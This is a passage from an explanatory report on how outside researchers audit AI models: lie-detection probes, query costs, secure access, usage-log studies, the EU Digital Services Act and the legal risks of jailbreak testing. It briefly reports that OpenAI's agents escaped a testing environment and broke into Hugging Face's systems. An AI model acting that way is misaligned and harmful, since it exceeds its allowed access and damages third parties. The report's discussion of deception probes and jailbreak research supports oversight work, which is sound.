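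The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With the most data and the deepest access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for one kind of lie it fell to chance. More training data often made this worse, and so did deeper access in some cases, perhaps because the probes had learned peculiarities of the kind of lie they were trained on. An auditor who calibrates a lie detector on known cases and then uses it on a new product could therefore be badly misled, even with white-box access.

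The study supports the modest claim that the right amount of access depends on the task and that more queries can sometimes make up for less access. It doesn't refute Casper and colleagues' case for white-box access, because the experiments stopped at hidden layers and left out training data, fine-tuning and gradient-based attacks, which are central to that case. Two of the three tasks used tiny models on artificial data. The contour plots show the best of 64 runs, so they make the results look better than a typical run would. Goyal and colleagues also knew the correct answers when they trained the probes, whereas an auditor of a closed product seldom has thousands of replies already marked as honest or false.

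### The price of ruling out a rare failure

Researchers with only black-box access can make up for some of what they lack by running the model more times, but the number of runs they need rises quickly as failures get rarer. Suppose a model fails with probability *p* in each run, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*) for small *p*. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, a researcher who sees no failure in *n* runs can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

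To show that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 runs, a researcher needs about 30,000 runs with no failures. If each run produces 5,000 output tokens and a million tokens cost $20, a run costs ten cents and the study costs $3,000. If the model works as an agent and produces a million tokens per run, the study costs $600,000. The usual $1,000 in research credits pays for 10,000 short runs, enough to show a failure rate below roughly 1 in 3,300. Showing that a failure happens less than once in a million runs would cost $300,000 with short runs and $60 million with long ones.

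The sum covers only output tokens. The researcher also pays for input, which can be expensive for an agent that rereads its earlier work at every step, and for any tools or servers it uses. Someone then has to judge the results, and reading 30,000 transcripts at two minutes each takes 1,000 hours. A second model can grade them faster, but if it misses half the failures, the true bound is twice as high. If one run fails, the researcher needs about 47,000 runs with only that one failure to support the same claim. Every comparison, whether of two versions, two languages or a filter on and off, needs its own set of runs.

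The assumption of independence is a bigger problem than the cost of the queries. A researcher who asks 100 questions 300 times each learns a lot about those 100 questions and little about the millions that users ask. The bound applies only to the mixture of inputs she chose, so it doesn't cover an attacker who tries one variation after another until something works. One clever attack may reveal more about that risk than 30,000 ordinary questions, and gradients help researchers find it.

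### Versions, time and help

All 30,000 runs have to go to the same model. DeepSeek changed the system behind "deepseek-chat" about every two months, so a year-long study of "deepseek-chat" could have mixed answers from six or seven systems. Suppose one team found that the model missed a drug interaction in 12% of conversations, and a second team found 4% six months later. The first team may have made a mistake, or the model may have improved. Without access to the old system, nobody can repeat the first experiment to find out.

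Researchers at least know when a model has been withdrawn, but a withdrawal can make it impossible to replicate a study. After Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its API, researchers could still use it through Amazon for a few months, but they had to assume that both companies served the model in the same way.

Researchers need a dated version of the model that doesn't change, notice before the developer withdraws it, and some way to use it afterwards. The notice has to be long because a study that follows users for six months may spend another six in peer review, and reviewers can ask for new runs. Charnock and colleagues add that stable access makes it harder for developers to report only their best runs, because outsiders can repeat the whole set.

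Bucknall and colleagues suggest identifying each model version by an arbitrary number, which would show that two studies used the same version without revealing anything about how it works. A developer could still attach the number to a different model, and proving that it hasn't would require cryptographic methods that are not ready. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to list the conditions they depend on and to expire automatically when one of those conditions no longer holds, for example when the developer replaces the model.

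Speed matters as well as price. At one run a minute, 30,000 short runs take three weeks. If the model produces 100 tokens a second, a run of a million tokens takes almost three hours, and 30,000 of those take five weeks even with 100 going at once. That is longer than the 20 working days the EU code treats as enough for most evaluations before release. Evaluators have often had less, and those who tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release got about a week. Charnock and colleagues say that in one to three weeks, evaluators can use existing tools to find obvious faults but rarely have time to build new tests or repeat failed ones.

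Deeper access also takes more equipment and more help. Researchers who want a large model's activations need the processors to run it and somebody who knows how the system fits together. After an early outside audit of one of its models, Anthropic said its staff could have helped find more if they had known more about the auditors' method. Bucknall and colleagues accept that this may be true, but would rather give auditors better access and information than have them tell the developer how they plan to test its model. The auditors might then spend time rediscovering what the developer already knows, but that seems worthwhile for an independent result.

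### Secrets on both sides

Developers have good reasons to be careful about granting access. The weights of a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars to produce, and a thief who copies them gets most of that value at once. Researchers have shown that token probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, such as the width of its layers. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only version to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several companies might also carry one firm's methods to another without meaning to.

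Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, tried to match each of these dangers to the access that creates it. They wrote the report for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence and security think tank, with support from Google. It draws on three workshops and on consultations, which together involved 39 experts. The ratings are expert judgements rather than measured frequencies, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative.

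One assessment rates the ability to change a model's weights or safeguards as the most dangerous kind of access, and ordinary queries as among the safest overall. But even ordinary queries could help a competitor train a copy on the model's answers, a practice known as distillation. OpenAI has said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this through OpenAI's API. Any customer could try the same, so refusing researchers an account would do little to prevent it.

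The worst leak in their report came from sharing copies of a model. In February 2023 Meta sent LLaMA to approved researchers, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Stolen or borrowed credentials are another risk. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, describes a reported breach in April 2026 in which an unauthorised group used access meant for a contractor to reach Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was then in limited release.

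Both problems have fairly ordinary remedies. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let researchers run their analyses there. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access, because researchers can do almost anything with the model except copy it. Hurel and colleagues recommend accounts that expire automatically, hardware security keys, access only to what the task requires, and workspaces from which nobody can export files. For the most sensitive records, Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team read them on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

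Supervised work on site protects the company's secrets, but it can also leave the company in control of the inquiry. After OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three outside researchers spent six days in OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues recount that they had seven questions agreed in advance and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information from their report. They saw material that no API would have shown them, but they could not run even the most basic black-box test on the main model involved because they were not allowed to query it.

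Evaluators also have reasons to keep their test questions and methods secret from developers. If a developer sees the questions, they may end up in the next model's training data, and later scores will mean little. If it knows the method, it can improve the score without fixing the underlying fault. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that recognised official emissions tests. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and runs the model itself.

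Bucknall and colleagues define the privacy problem with sets. Let *P* be the information each side wants to keep private and *R* the information it needs from the other, with the subscripts *M* for the model's owner and *E* for the evaluator. The problem exists if *P*ₘ ∩ *R*ₑ is not empty, meaning that the evaluator needs something the owner wants to hide. It is mutual if *P*ₑ ∩ *R*ₘ is also not empty. The owner may have no interest in the test questions themselves, but it wants to be sure that the evaluator is keeping to the agreement, and the easiest way to check is to watch the evaluator's queries, which contain the questions.

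Common security measures make this worse. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers log sessions and review query patterns, which is a sensible precaution against theft but also exposes the evaluator's method. Some developers offer not to retain data, but outsiders can't verify that they keep this promise. For this reason, the organisers of ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles for testing AI reasoning, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set and kept their fully private questions away from the company's API.

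Several techniques might protect both sides, but none is ready for a full audit of a leading model:

- **A trusted intermediary** could see everything and pass on only what each side may know. This needs no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to agree on someone impartial.
- **Zero-knowledge proofs** are cryptographic methods that prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. A developer could use one to show that a particular model produced a result while keeping the weights secret. The auditing schemes that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed all let the developer see the audit, and Charnock and colleagues doubt that such tools can yet cope efficiently with very large computations.
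- **Secure enclaves** are sealed areas of a processor whose contents stay hidden even from the machine's operator. The model and the test questions can meet there without either side seeing the other's secrets. A trial in 2024 showed that this can work, but it covered only benchmark tests and revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. All parties also had to be online at the same time.

Bucknall and colleagues point to two improvements that developers could make without waiting for these techniques. They could identify the exact version under test and confirm that it is the one the public uses, and they could share token probabilities under a contract that forbids attempts to reconstruct the model. For many studies of released models, these would help more than a sealed processor, because the researcher needs to know which model she is testing and run it enough times to trust the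 result, but doesn't need the weights.

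## How can outsiders measure a model's effects on people?

Suppose a woman who sleeps poorly talks to a model about it. To find out whether she put off seeing her doctor, a researcher has to read her conversations or ask her. The developer holds the records of those conversations and rarely shares them.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the AI developer Anthropic, gives four reasons why usage data is hard to study and share. Users tell chatbots private things about themselves and their employers. Staff who read conversations all day may come across distressing material. Usage data could reveal a company's customers to competitors, which discourages developers from releasing it even where the public would benefit. And people send millions of messages a day, far more than any team could read.

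Researchers have tried to get evidence in four ways. A company can analyse its own logs and publish summaries, or run a trial with a university. Users can give researchers their conversations, or researchers can run an experiment that needs nothing from the company. The methods differ in what they can measure, who can find a result the developer dislikes, and who can publish it.

### Summaries of the company's logs

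Clio is Anthropic's system for summarising how people use its Claude models without having staff read the conversations. A model reads each conversation in a sample and notes a few attributes, such as the topic, under instructions to leave out anything private. For a user who sleeps poorly, the note might be "asks for advice about sleeping pills". Clio then converts each note into a list of numbers (an embedding), so that notes with similar meanings get similar numbers. It sorts these into groups using k-means, a standard method. Next, a model reads examples from each group and writes a title and a summary. Clio arranges the thousands of groups in a hierarchy that staff can browse.

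Several steps protect privacy. The instructions tell the model to omit private details from its notes and its descriptions of the groups. Clio discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations. Finally, a model checks every summary, and Clio removes those that still contain private information. Anthropic defines "private" broadly, so that a summary shouldn't identify a village of 100 people or a firm of 15.

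None of this mathematically guarantees privacy. Differential privacy does, by adding calculated noise to results so that no single person's data can noticeably change them, but it is hard to apply to written summaries. Anthropic relied on testing instead, and an audit of 5,000 conversations found no private data in the final groups. Outside researchers have begun to look for weaknesses. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) is about extracting private information from such summaries.

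Anthropic also tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 artificial conversations that a model had written on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations are probably harder to sort, because people change the subject and aren't writing to fit an assigned topic. Analyzing 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

OpenAI used a similar approach in *How People Use ChatGPT*, a study by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues that covers its consumer product from the launch in November 2022 to July 2025. All the researchers except the Harvard economist David Deming come from OpenAI's economic research team, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reveals How (and Which) People Are Using ChatGPT*. A program classified a sample of about 1.1 million conversations, and nobody on the team saw what users had written, as the HBS AI Institute at Harvard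 Business School explains. For some analyses, the team used a data clean room, a secure system that released results only for groups of at least 100 people.

*What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a study summary from the United Nations University (UNU), reports that about 49% of messages asked for information or advice, 40% asked ChatGPT to carry out a task, and 11% expressed something without asking for either. About one message in ten involved tutoring. UNU notes that the study left out business and education accounts, users under 18 and people who weren't logged in. The study therefore can't show how children use ChatGPT, which parents and regulators especially want to know.

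With more than a million conversations, chance hardly affects such percentages: a share of 10% has a margin of error of about 0.06 percentage points. Classification errors matter much more, especially for rare behaviour. Suppose 1% of conversations show emotional dependence, and the classification program catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It will report 2.88% (0.9% plus 1.98%), nearly three times the true share, and a larger sample won't correct the error.

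The rule against small groups also hides rare behaviour. *CLIOPATRA* gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum size. In a sample of a million, that minimum would remove any pattern that occurs less than once in 20,000 conversations. On a service with 50 million conversations a day, such a pattern could occur more than 2,000 times daily without appearing in a summary, unless an analyst drew a narrower sample. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding rare behaviour and can't prove that something doesn't happen. It also can't show what users do after they close the app.

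Outsiders can check part of this work. Anthropic published Clio's instructions and ran the system on a public collection of conversations, so other researchers can repeat the method on that collection. Anthropic also uses Clio for its Economic Index, a series of reports on the kinds of work people give to Claude, and releases the aggregated figures for economists to analyse. But outsiders can't draw a second sample from the logs, see which groups the privacy check removed, or count how many real conversations the model misunderstood. They also can't know which questions the company studied without publishing the results.

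For its own safety work, Anthropic uses a version of Clio without the minimum group size or the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace results back to individual accounts. Anthropic has published some of the unflattering findings from this version. For example, its safety filters had flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group titled as unconstrained role play with sensitive themes. Only Anthropic could have found that figure, so nobody else could have published it if the company had decided not to. Deming could presumably have taken his name off the ChatGPT paper if he had disagreed with it, but he would have had no data of his own for a different paper.

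### A trial run together with the company

In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies of emotional use of ChatGPT. OpenAI analysed its logs, and the MIT team ran a randomised trial, in which researchers assign each participant a version of a product at random. The groups differ only by chance at the start, so a later difference between them is evidence of an effect.

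For the log study in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) built 25 classifiers to detect signs such as loneliness, requests for support or the chatbot's use of pet names. They compared heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode, a feature for talking to ChatGPT aloud, with a random sample of the feature's users. Heavy users were those who had ranked among the top 1,000 by number of messages on at least one day. The team also surveyed both groups and received 4,076 responses. They could link users' answers to the classifications of their conversations, which outside researchers could not do with a survey of their own.

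OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a summary written jointly with MIT, leads with the finding that emotional engagement is rare. Most conversations contained few emotional signs, but a small group of heavy users produced a large share of those signs. The percentage of emotional messages may well be small, but on a service with 2.5 billion daily messages, one in a thousand is 2.5 million a day. The summary also mentions "nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions", which seems to refer to the roughly 36 million classifications in the paper, though there were only a little over three million conversations.

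The survey has a selection problem beyond the usual one of people choosing whether to answer. It appeared only on ChatGPT's website, while Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones, so people who used the voice feature but never visited the website could not have seen the survey.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) describes the trial in full. The researchers recruited American adults through an online platform and paid them $100 to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly assigned each participant to one of nine combinations of chatbot mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and conversation type (personal, impersonal or open-ended). Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

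The abstract reports no significant effects of the assigned versions. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes whichever version they got. The paper's discussion also describes benefits of voice over text that fade with heavy use. But participants chose how long to talk, so comparisons that depend on time spent are not randomized, and lonely people may simply talk to chatbots more. The abstract's more cautious account is safer to rely on.

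A trial that finds "no significant effect" may have missed a small one. With 981 people in three equal groups of 327, a simple comparison of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations (2.8 × √(2/327), where 2.8 combines the usual thresholds for significance and power). Adjusting for people's starting scores, as Fang and colleagues did, makes the trial more sensitive. Even so, a trial of this size could miss an effect that is slight for each user but matters a good deal across hundreds of millions of users.

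A bigger weakness is that only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled completed the study. For example, the researchers excluded anyone who missed the daily task three days in a row. If some people stopped because the chatbot upset or bored them, the remaining participants would give too favourable or too narrow a picture. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so researchers can use it to compare versions of ChatGPT, but not to determine whether using ChatGPT is better or worse than not using it.

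The project's trial offers more protection against a suppressed result than its log study. For the trial, the researchers registered their questions and hypotheses in advance, and participants agreed to share their conversations. OpenAI removed personal details and passed the data to MIT, where the university team could reanalyse it, so an unwelcome finding would have been hard to hide. In the log study, only OpenAI had access to the conversations, and its pipeline kept only the classifications. MIT staff contributed to that paper, but an outsider who doubts a classification can't check the conversation behind it and can only run the published classifiers on other data.

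### Conversations that users hand over

Researchers can also get conversations from users. The best-known collection is WildChat, which Zhao and colleagues described in *WildChat: 1M ChatGPT Interaction Logs in the Wild* (2024). They put a free chatbot online that ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through OpenAI's ordinary API. Visitors didn't need an account, but they had to agree to let the researchers record and release their conversations. The team gathered one million conversations in about a year. Automated filters classified more than a tenth of users' messages as toxic.

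That toxicity rate describes the people who used this website and can't be assumed to hold for ChatGPT as a whole. The site was hosted on Hugging Face, which mostly attracts people who work with AI, and it let them use a model anonymously and for free when others had to pay. Tamkin and colleagues found that coding was popular in both WildChat and Claude's logs, but WildChat also contained many requests to write prompts for image generators.

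In return, anyone can check the work by reading the conversations or applying a different definition of toxicity, and can publish the results without asking OpenAI. OpenAI could have closed the account behind the chatbot while the chatbot was running, but it can't take back a collection that thousands of people have downloaded.

In a newer form of data donation, users download their own chat history from the product and give it to researchers. European data protection law entitles them to a copy of their personal data. These conversations come from everyday use rather than an artificial setting like WildChat's, and researchers can also send donors a questionnaire. They could ask the poor sleeper whether she saw a doctor, which a company's logs don't show, and compare her answer with the four months of advice she received.

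People who donate their chat histories to researchers differ from other users. Those with embarrassing conversations may refuse to take part or may delete those conversations first, and they may be the ones that matter most for a study of harm. Chat histories also contain information about husbands, colleagues and patients who never agreed to share it. And donated conversations show only what happened to people who used the chatbot, so researchers who want to know its effect have to compare them with similar people who didn't use it.

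### Experiments that need nothing from the company

An experiment supplies that comparison. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at the evaluator METR tested whether AI tools made programmers faster. They recruited 16 programmers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from their own projects, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to be done with or without access to AI. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude models, which any customer could buy.

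Before the study, the programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed AI had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks with AI took 19% longer. The trial was valuable partly because a survey of the same people would have found a large gain in speed. The result applied to a small group of experts who knew their code extremely well and used tools from early 2025. METR warned against extending it to other programmers.

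METR began a larger study in August 2025 with 57 programmers, but in February 2026 it said it no longer trusted the design. The raw figures now pointed to time savings of about 18% for programmers from the first study and 4% for new recruits, though both uncertainty ranges included zero. But some programmers had refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI for half their tasks, and between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR thought the study likely understated AI's benefit, since those may have been the tasks where AI helped most, and it began changing the design.

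In trials of chatbots' effects on health or loneliness, the people who depend on the product and would lose most by giving it up could be the least willing to join the group without it. Researchers could ask people to give up the product for two weeks rather than six months, or study new users before they form a habit. Both designs miss harms that develop slowly, which are often the reason for the study.

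METR could find and publish awkward results in both years without an AI developer's permission because it chose the tasks, recruited the programmers and held the data. The first result was unwelcome to companies that sell coding tools, and the second weakened METR's own best-known finding.

The second experiment concerns a risk that developers often cite. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether language models help people without laboratory training carry out biological work. The study randomly assigned 153 novices to use either models and the internet or the internet only. Over eight weeks, the participants worked through practical tasks in a real laboratory. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

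Those percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, the trial can rule out a dramatic benefit from the models of mid-2025 but could have missed a moderate one. Developers have released much more capable models since then. The study is still better evidence than a written test of biology knowledge, because someone who knows the right answer may not be able to do the laboratory work. Such evidence takes a lot of work to collect, since eight weeks in the laboratory for 153 people produced only about nine successes.

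Such experiments let researchers control the question and the data, but can't show how common a behaviour is among real users. They are also slow. By the time Hong and colleagues had results, the models they had tested were no longer the leading ones.

### What happened when Meta let researchers in

Social media researchers had the same problem a few years earlier, and one project with Meta shows what a company's cooperation can and can't provide. Before the 2020 US election, Meta agreed to work with 17 outside academics to study how Facebook and Instagram affected voters. Meta covered the research costs but did not pay the academics. The academics registered their plans in advance, and the lead academics had final say over the papers' text. Meta's staff handled the raw data and ran the analyses because the academics weren't allowed to see users' private information.

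Guess and colleagues published one of the main results in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023). For three months they replaced the usual feed, which an algorithm sorts to hold people's attention, with one that showed the newest posts first. More than 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part. Those with the newest-first feed spent less time on the platforms and saw more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political views and polarisation didn't measurably change. Outside researchers couldn't have run this experiment alone, because only Meta could change the feed.

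The project also had an official observer, the communication scholar Michael Wagner. In *Independence by permission* (2023), he judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but did not recommend the arrangement for future studies. Meta's staff knew what data existed and how the systems worked, while the academics could ask only about things they had heard of. Meta shaped the work through this knowledge without needing to censor anything. The study also required Meta's permission to take place at all.

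A year later, Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that Meta had made emergency changes to its usual algorithm around the election. They estimated that the changes had reduced the share of misinformation in users' feeds by roughly a quarter, and that the effect wore off when Meta reversed them the following spring. The experiment had therefore compared the newest-first feed with a version of the ordinary feed that contained less misinformation than usual, which could easily have misled readers who took the results as a verdict on Facebook's normal algorithm.

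The comparison is still valid for the feed that Meta ran at the time, because people were assigned to the two groups at random and both groups used Facebook in the same weeks. The dispute was over how far the result applied to other periods. The academics' control over the paper's text doesn't settle that, because they still depended on Meta for a full account of the product they were testing. Developers change chatbots at least as often as Meta changes its feed, and the four-week OpenAI and MIT trial would face the same question if ChatGPT's behaviour changed during the trial.

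### A legal right to the data

The EU has tried to give researchers a legal right to companies' data, so that they don't depend on the companies' permission. Its Digital Services Act has special rules for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess their "systemic risks", a term this law uses more broadly than the AI Act does, to include effects on elections, children and mental well-being. Article 40 gives researchers access to data to study those risks.

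Under Article 40(4), "vetted" researchers can ask for data that the public can't see. They apply to a national regulator called the Digital Services Coordinator. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can keep the data safe and promise to publish the results free of charge. If the regulator approves, it orders the company to provide the data. The company can object that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. It must then suggest an alternative, and the regulator decides.

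Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see on the service, and researchers don't need vetting to use it. The Commission enforced this provision in December 2025, when it fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first time it had put an AI chatbot under the Digital Services Act's strictest rules (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). OpenAI has four months to comply, so the new duties start in January 2027 (European Commission, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*). Until then, researchers can't use Article 40 to obtain data from OpenAI.

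Outside researchers can already use vetted access under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) to study AI answers in Google Search, which has been under these rules for longer than ChatGPT. Google Search shows AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its results. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is using vetted access to investigate whether these summaries take readers away from news sites.

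It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* quotes the Commission calling ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it combines conversation with web search. The designation is based on the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. If the poor sleeper asks about her pills and ChatGPT searches the web for the answer, a researcher could plausibly request data about such searches. If the model answers from its training instead, OpenAI could argue that no search took place and the data fall outside the law.

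Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. They also note a precedent against this reading, since the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messages. Both work for AWO, a digital policy consultancy, and had explored ways to bring ChatGPT under the law three years earlier, so they aren't neutral about the decision. In *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, Mast (2026) also considers the classification defensible, but expects its consequences to depend on how the Commission applies rules written for search engines to a product that works differently.

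Public data will probably be of little use for studying ChatGPT, because almost everything that happens on a chatbot is private, whereas researchers can collect millions of public posts from a social network. How much researchers can learn will therefore depend mainly on their requests for non-public data under Article 40(4). Figures on how often ChatGPT cites medical sites should be fairly easy to obtain. Conversations about suicide would be far more valuable, but sharing them would be much harder to reconcile with the privacy of the people who had them. The regulator could require researchers to work in a secure system. Alternatively, OpenAI could offer data on how the conversations were categorized, like the data it used with MIT, but researchers would again have difficulty checking the categories.

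At a conference on search engines in September, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS described Article 40 as helpful but imperfect, according to Bruns's notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). Researchers also have to know what data to request, which was Wagner's complaint about Meta. The Commission's detailed rules, in force since October 2025, address this by requiring services to publish an overview of the data that researchers can request.

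Article 40 may let a researcher see how often ChatGPT discussed sleeping pills and what it recommended, but it doesn't oblige OpenAI to run experiments, such as giving half of its users a different version of the product and measuring what happens to them. For such experiments, researchers still need the company's agreement or enough money to recruit participants themselves.

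## Can researchers be sued, prosecuted or banned for testing a model?

Most researchers who work without a developer's help are still its customers and have accepted its terms. The developer can sue them for breaking the contract, and either the developer or a prosecutor can accuse them of breaking a statute, such as a law against hacking. The developer can also close their accounts without going to court or proving anything. Researchers have reported losing accounts for testing AI models, but lawsuits and prosecutions over such tests are still mostly a fear.

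### What the terms forbid

A developer's terms of service are a contract. They usually include a usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with the model. Longpre and colleagues reviewed these documents in 2024 and found that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Inflection and the image-generator company Midjourney all prohibited methods that published safety research relied on, such as jailbreaks.

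Later terms contain similar clauses. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 bar users from bypassing its safety measures, extracting output automatically or using output to develop competing models. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 forbids jailbreaks aimed at harmful output unless the company has authorised them beforehand. Google's general terms of May 2024 forbid jailbreaking and adversarial prompting outside its own safety and bug-testing programmes. Its separate policy on generative AI lets Google make exceptions for scientific or educational work at its discretion.

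Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot warns users with insomnia when their pills interact badly. She can type the question into the app by hand without breaking any of these rules. If she writes a script that asks it 10,000 times, OpenAI's clause on automatic extraction applies, so she would do better to pay for the API. If she tricks the model into describing a lethal dose to test its safeguard, she may breach all three companies' terms. A company might overlook the breach because she meant well, but she would still have broken its terms.

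A company that sues for breach of contract generally has to show what the breach cost it, and a few thousand paid queries cost it very little. The stakes are higher when the research could support a claim against the company. In 2023 Midjourney warned users that if they knowingly infringed copyright and this cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Longpre and colleagues read this as a way to deter research into whether the product copies protected images. They also point to the licence for Meta's open model Llama 2, which ends if the user brings an intellectual property claim over the model's outputs. The downloaded file would still run, but the researcher would no longer have permission to use it.

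In 2023 the social media company X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had reported on hate speech on the platform, partly for collecting posts in breach of X's terms. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its criticism, and X appealed. The nonprofit had spent eight months defending itself before the dismissal. A university with its own lawyers can handle such a suit more easily than a doctoral student can.

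### Is a jailbreak hacking?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, prohibits people from accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding the access they have. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and companies can sue, usually only if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year. Longpre and colleagues warn that a developer could use the act against researchers who access a model in ways the developer didn't intend, though they note that the legal analysis is complicated for attacks on AI models.

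Much of the complication is over what it means to exceed one's access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court considered a police officer who had searched a database for a licence plate in exchange for money. The court held that he had not broken the act, because he was entitled to use the database, whatever his reason. It compared access to a gate that is either up or down. On this view, a customer who asks a chatbot a forbidden question misuses a system that is open to her but does not break into it.

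The court did not decide whether a contract alone can close off access. A developer could also argue that a safety filter is a technical barrier and that a jailbreak gets around it. The researcher would answer that she reached no file or account that was closed to her, and only got a model she had paid to use to give an answer the developer didn't want it to give. Her argument seems stronger, but there is little case law to rely on. Her legal position would be much weaker if her attack exposed another customer's conversations.

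In 2020, researchers wanted to open fake accounts on job sites to test whether the sites discriminated by race or sex. A federal trial judge found that breaking a site's terms in this way would not by itself violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but other courts don't have to follow his ruling. A researcher's legal position is weaker after a ban. In 2016 an appeals court found that the company Power Ventures had broken the act by continuing to access Facebook's computers after Facebook told it to stop. A developer could use the same argument against a researcher who loses her account and comes back under another name.

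In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors that "good-faith security research should not be charged" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. To qualify, researchers must be testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to promote security or safety. The policy guides only federal prosecutors, so companies can still sue and states can still prosecute under their own laws. The department can also withdraw it.

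In its *Request to Develop a Charging Policy under the CFAA* (2024), HackerOne asked the Justice Department to protect good-faith tests of AI as well. HackerOne runs bug bounties for other companies, so it has a commercial interest in more testing. Eighteen months later, HackerOne (2025) told the White House's science office that the policy still did not explicitly cover tests for toxic content, unintended outcomes and other harms unrelated to security.

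### The copyright decision of 2024

Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act forbids breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a film disc. It can apply even to someone who then uses the work legally. Copyright also protects software, so researchers worried that a court might treat the controls around an AI model as a digital lock.

Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the US Copyright Office. In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for one to study bias in generative AI, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Section 1201 NPRM Includes Petitions for New Exemptions* (2023). The Hacking Policy Council, Longpre and his colleague Kevin Klyman then tried to broaden it to protect all good-faith research into whether AI is trustworthy, "not limited to security or safety", according to the council's *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning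 Class 4* (2024). The NTIA, the federal agency that advises the president on telecommunications, supported enabling such research. The Copyright Office recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian refused it in October 2024, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports.

The reasons for the refusal were more favorable to researchers than the refusal itself. Petitioners have to show that section 1201 is what hinders their work. In Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, Suzanne Wilson, then the Copyright Office's general counsel, explained that the office had found that an exemption would not cure any of the harms the petitioners described. For example, a researcher whose account a company has closed would still have no account. Wilson added that the office was not judging the merits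 of the research, which fell outside a rather technical statute.

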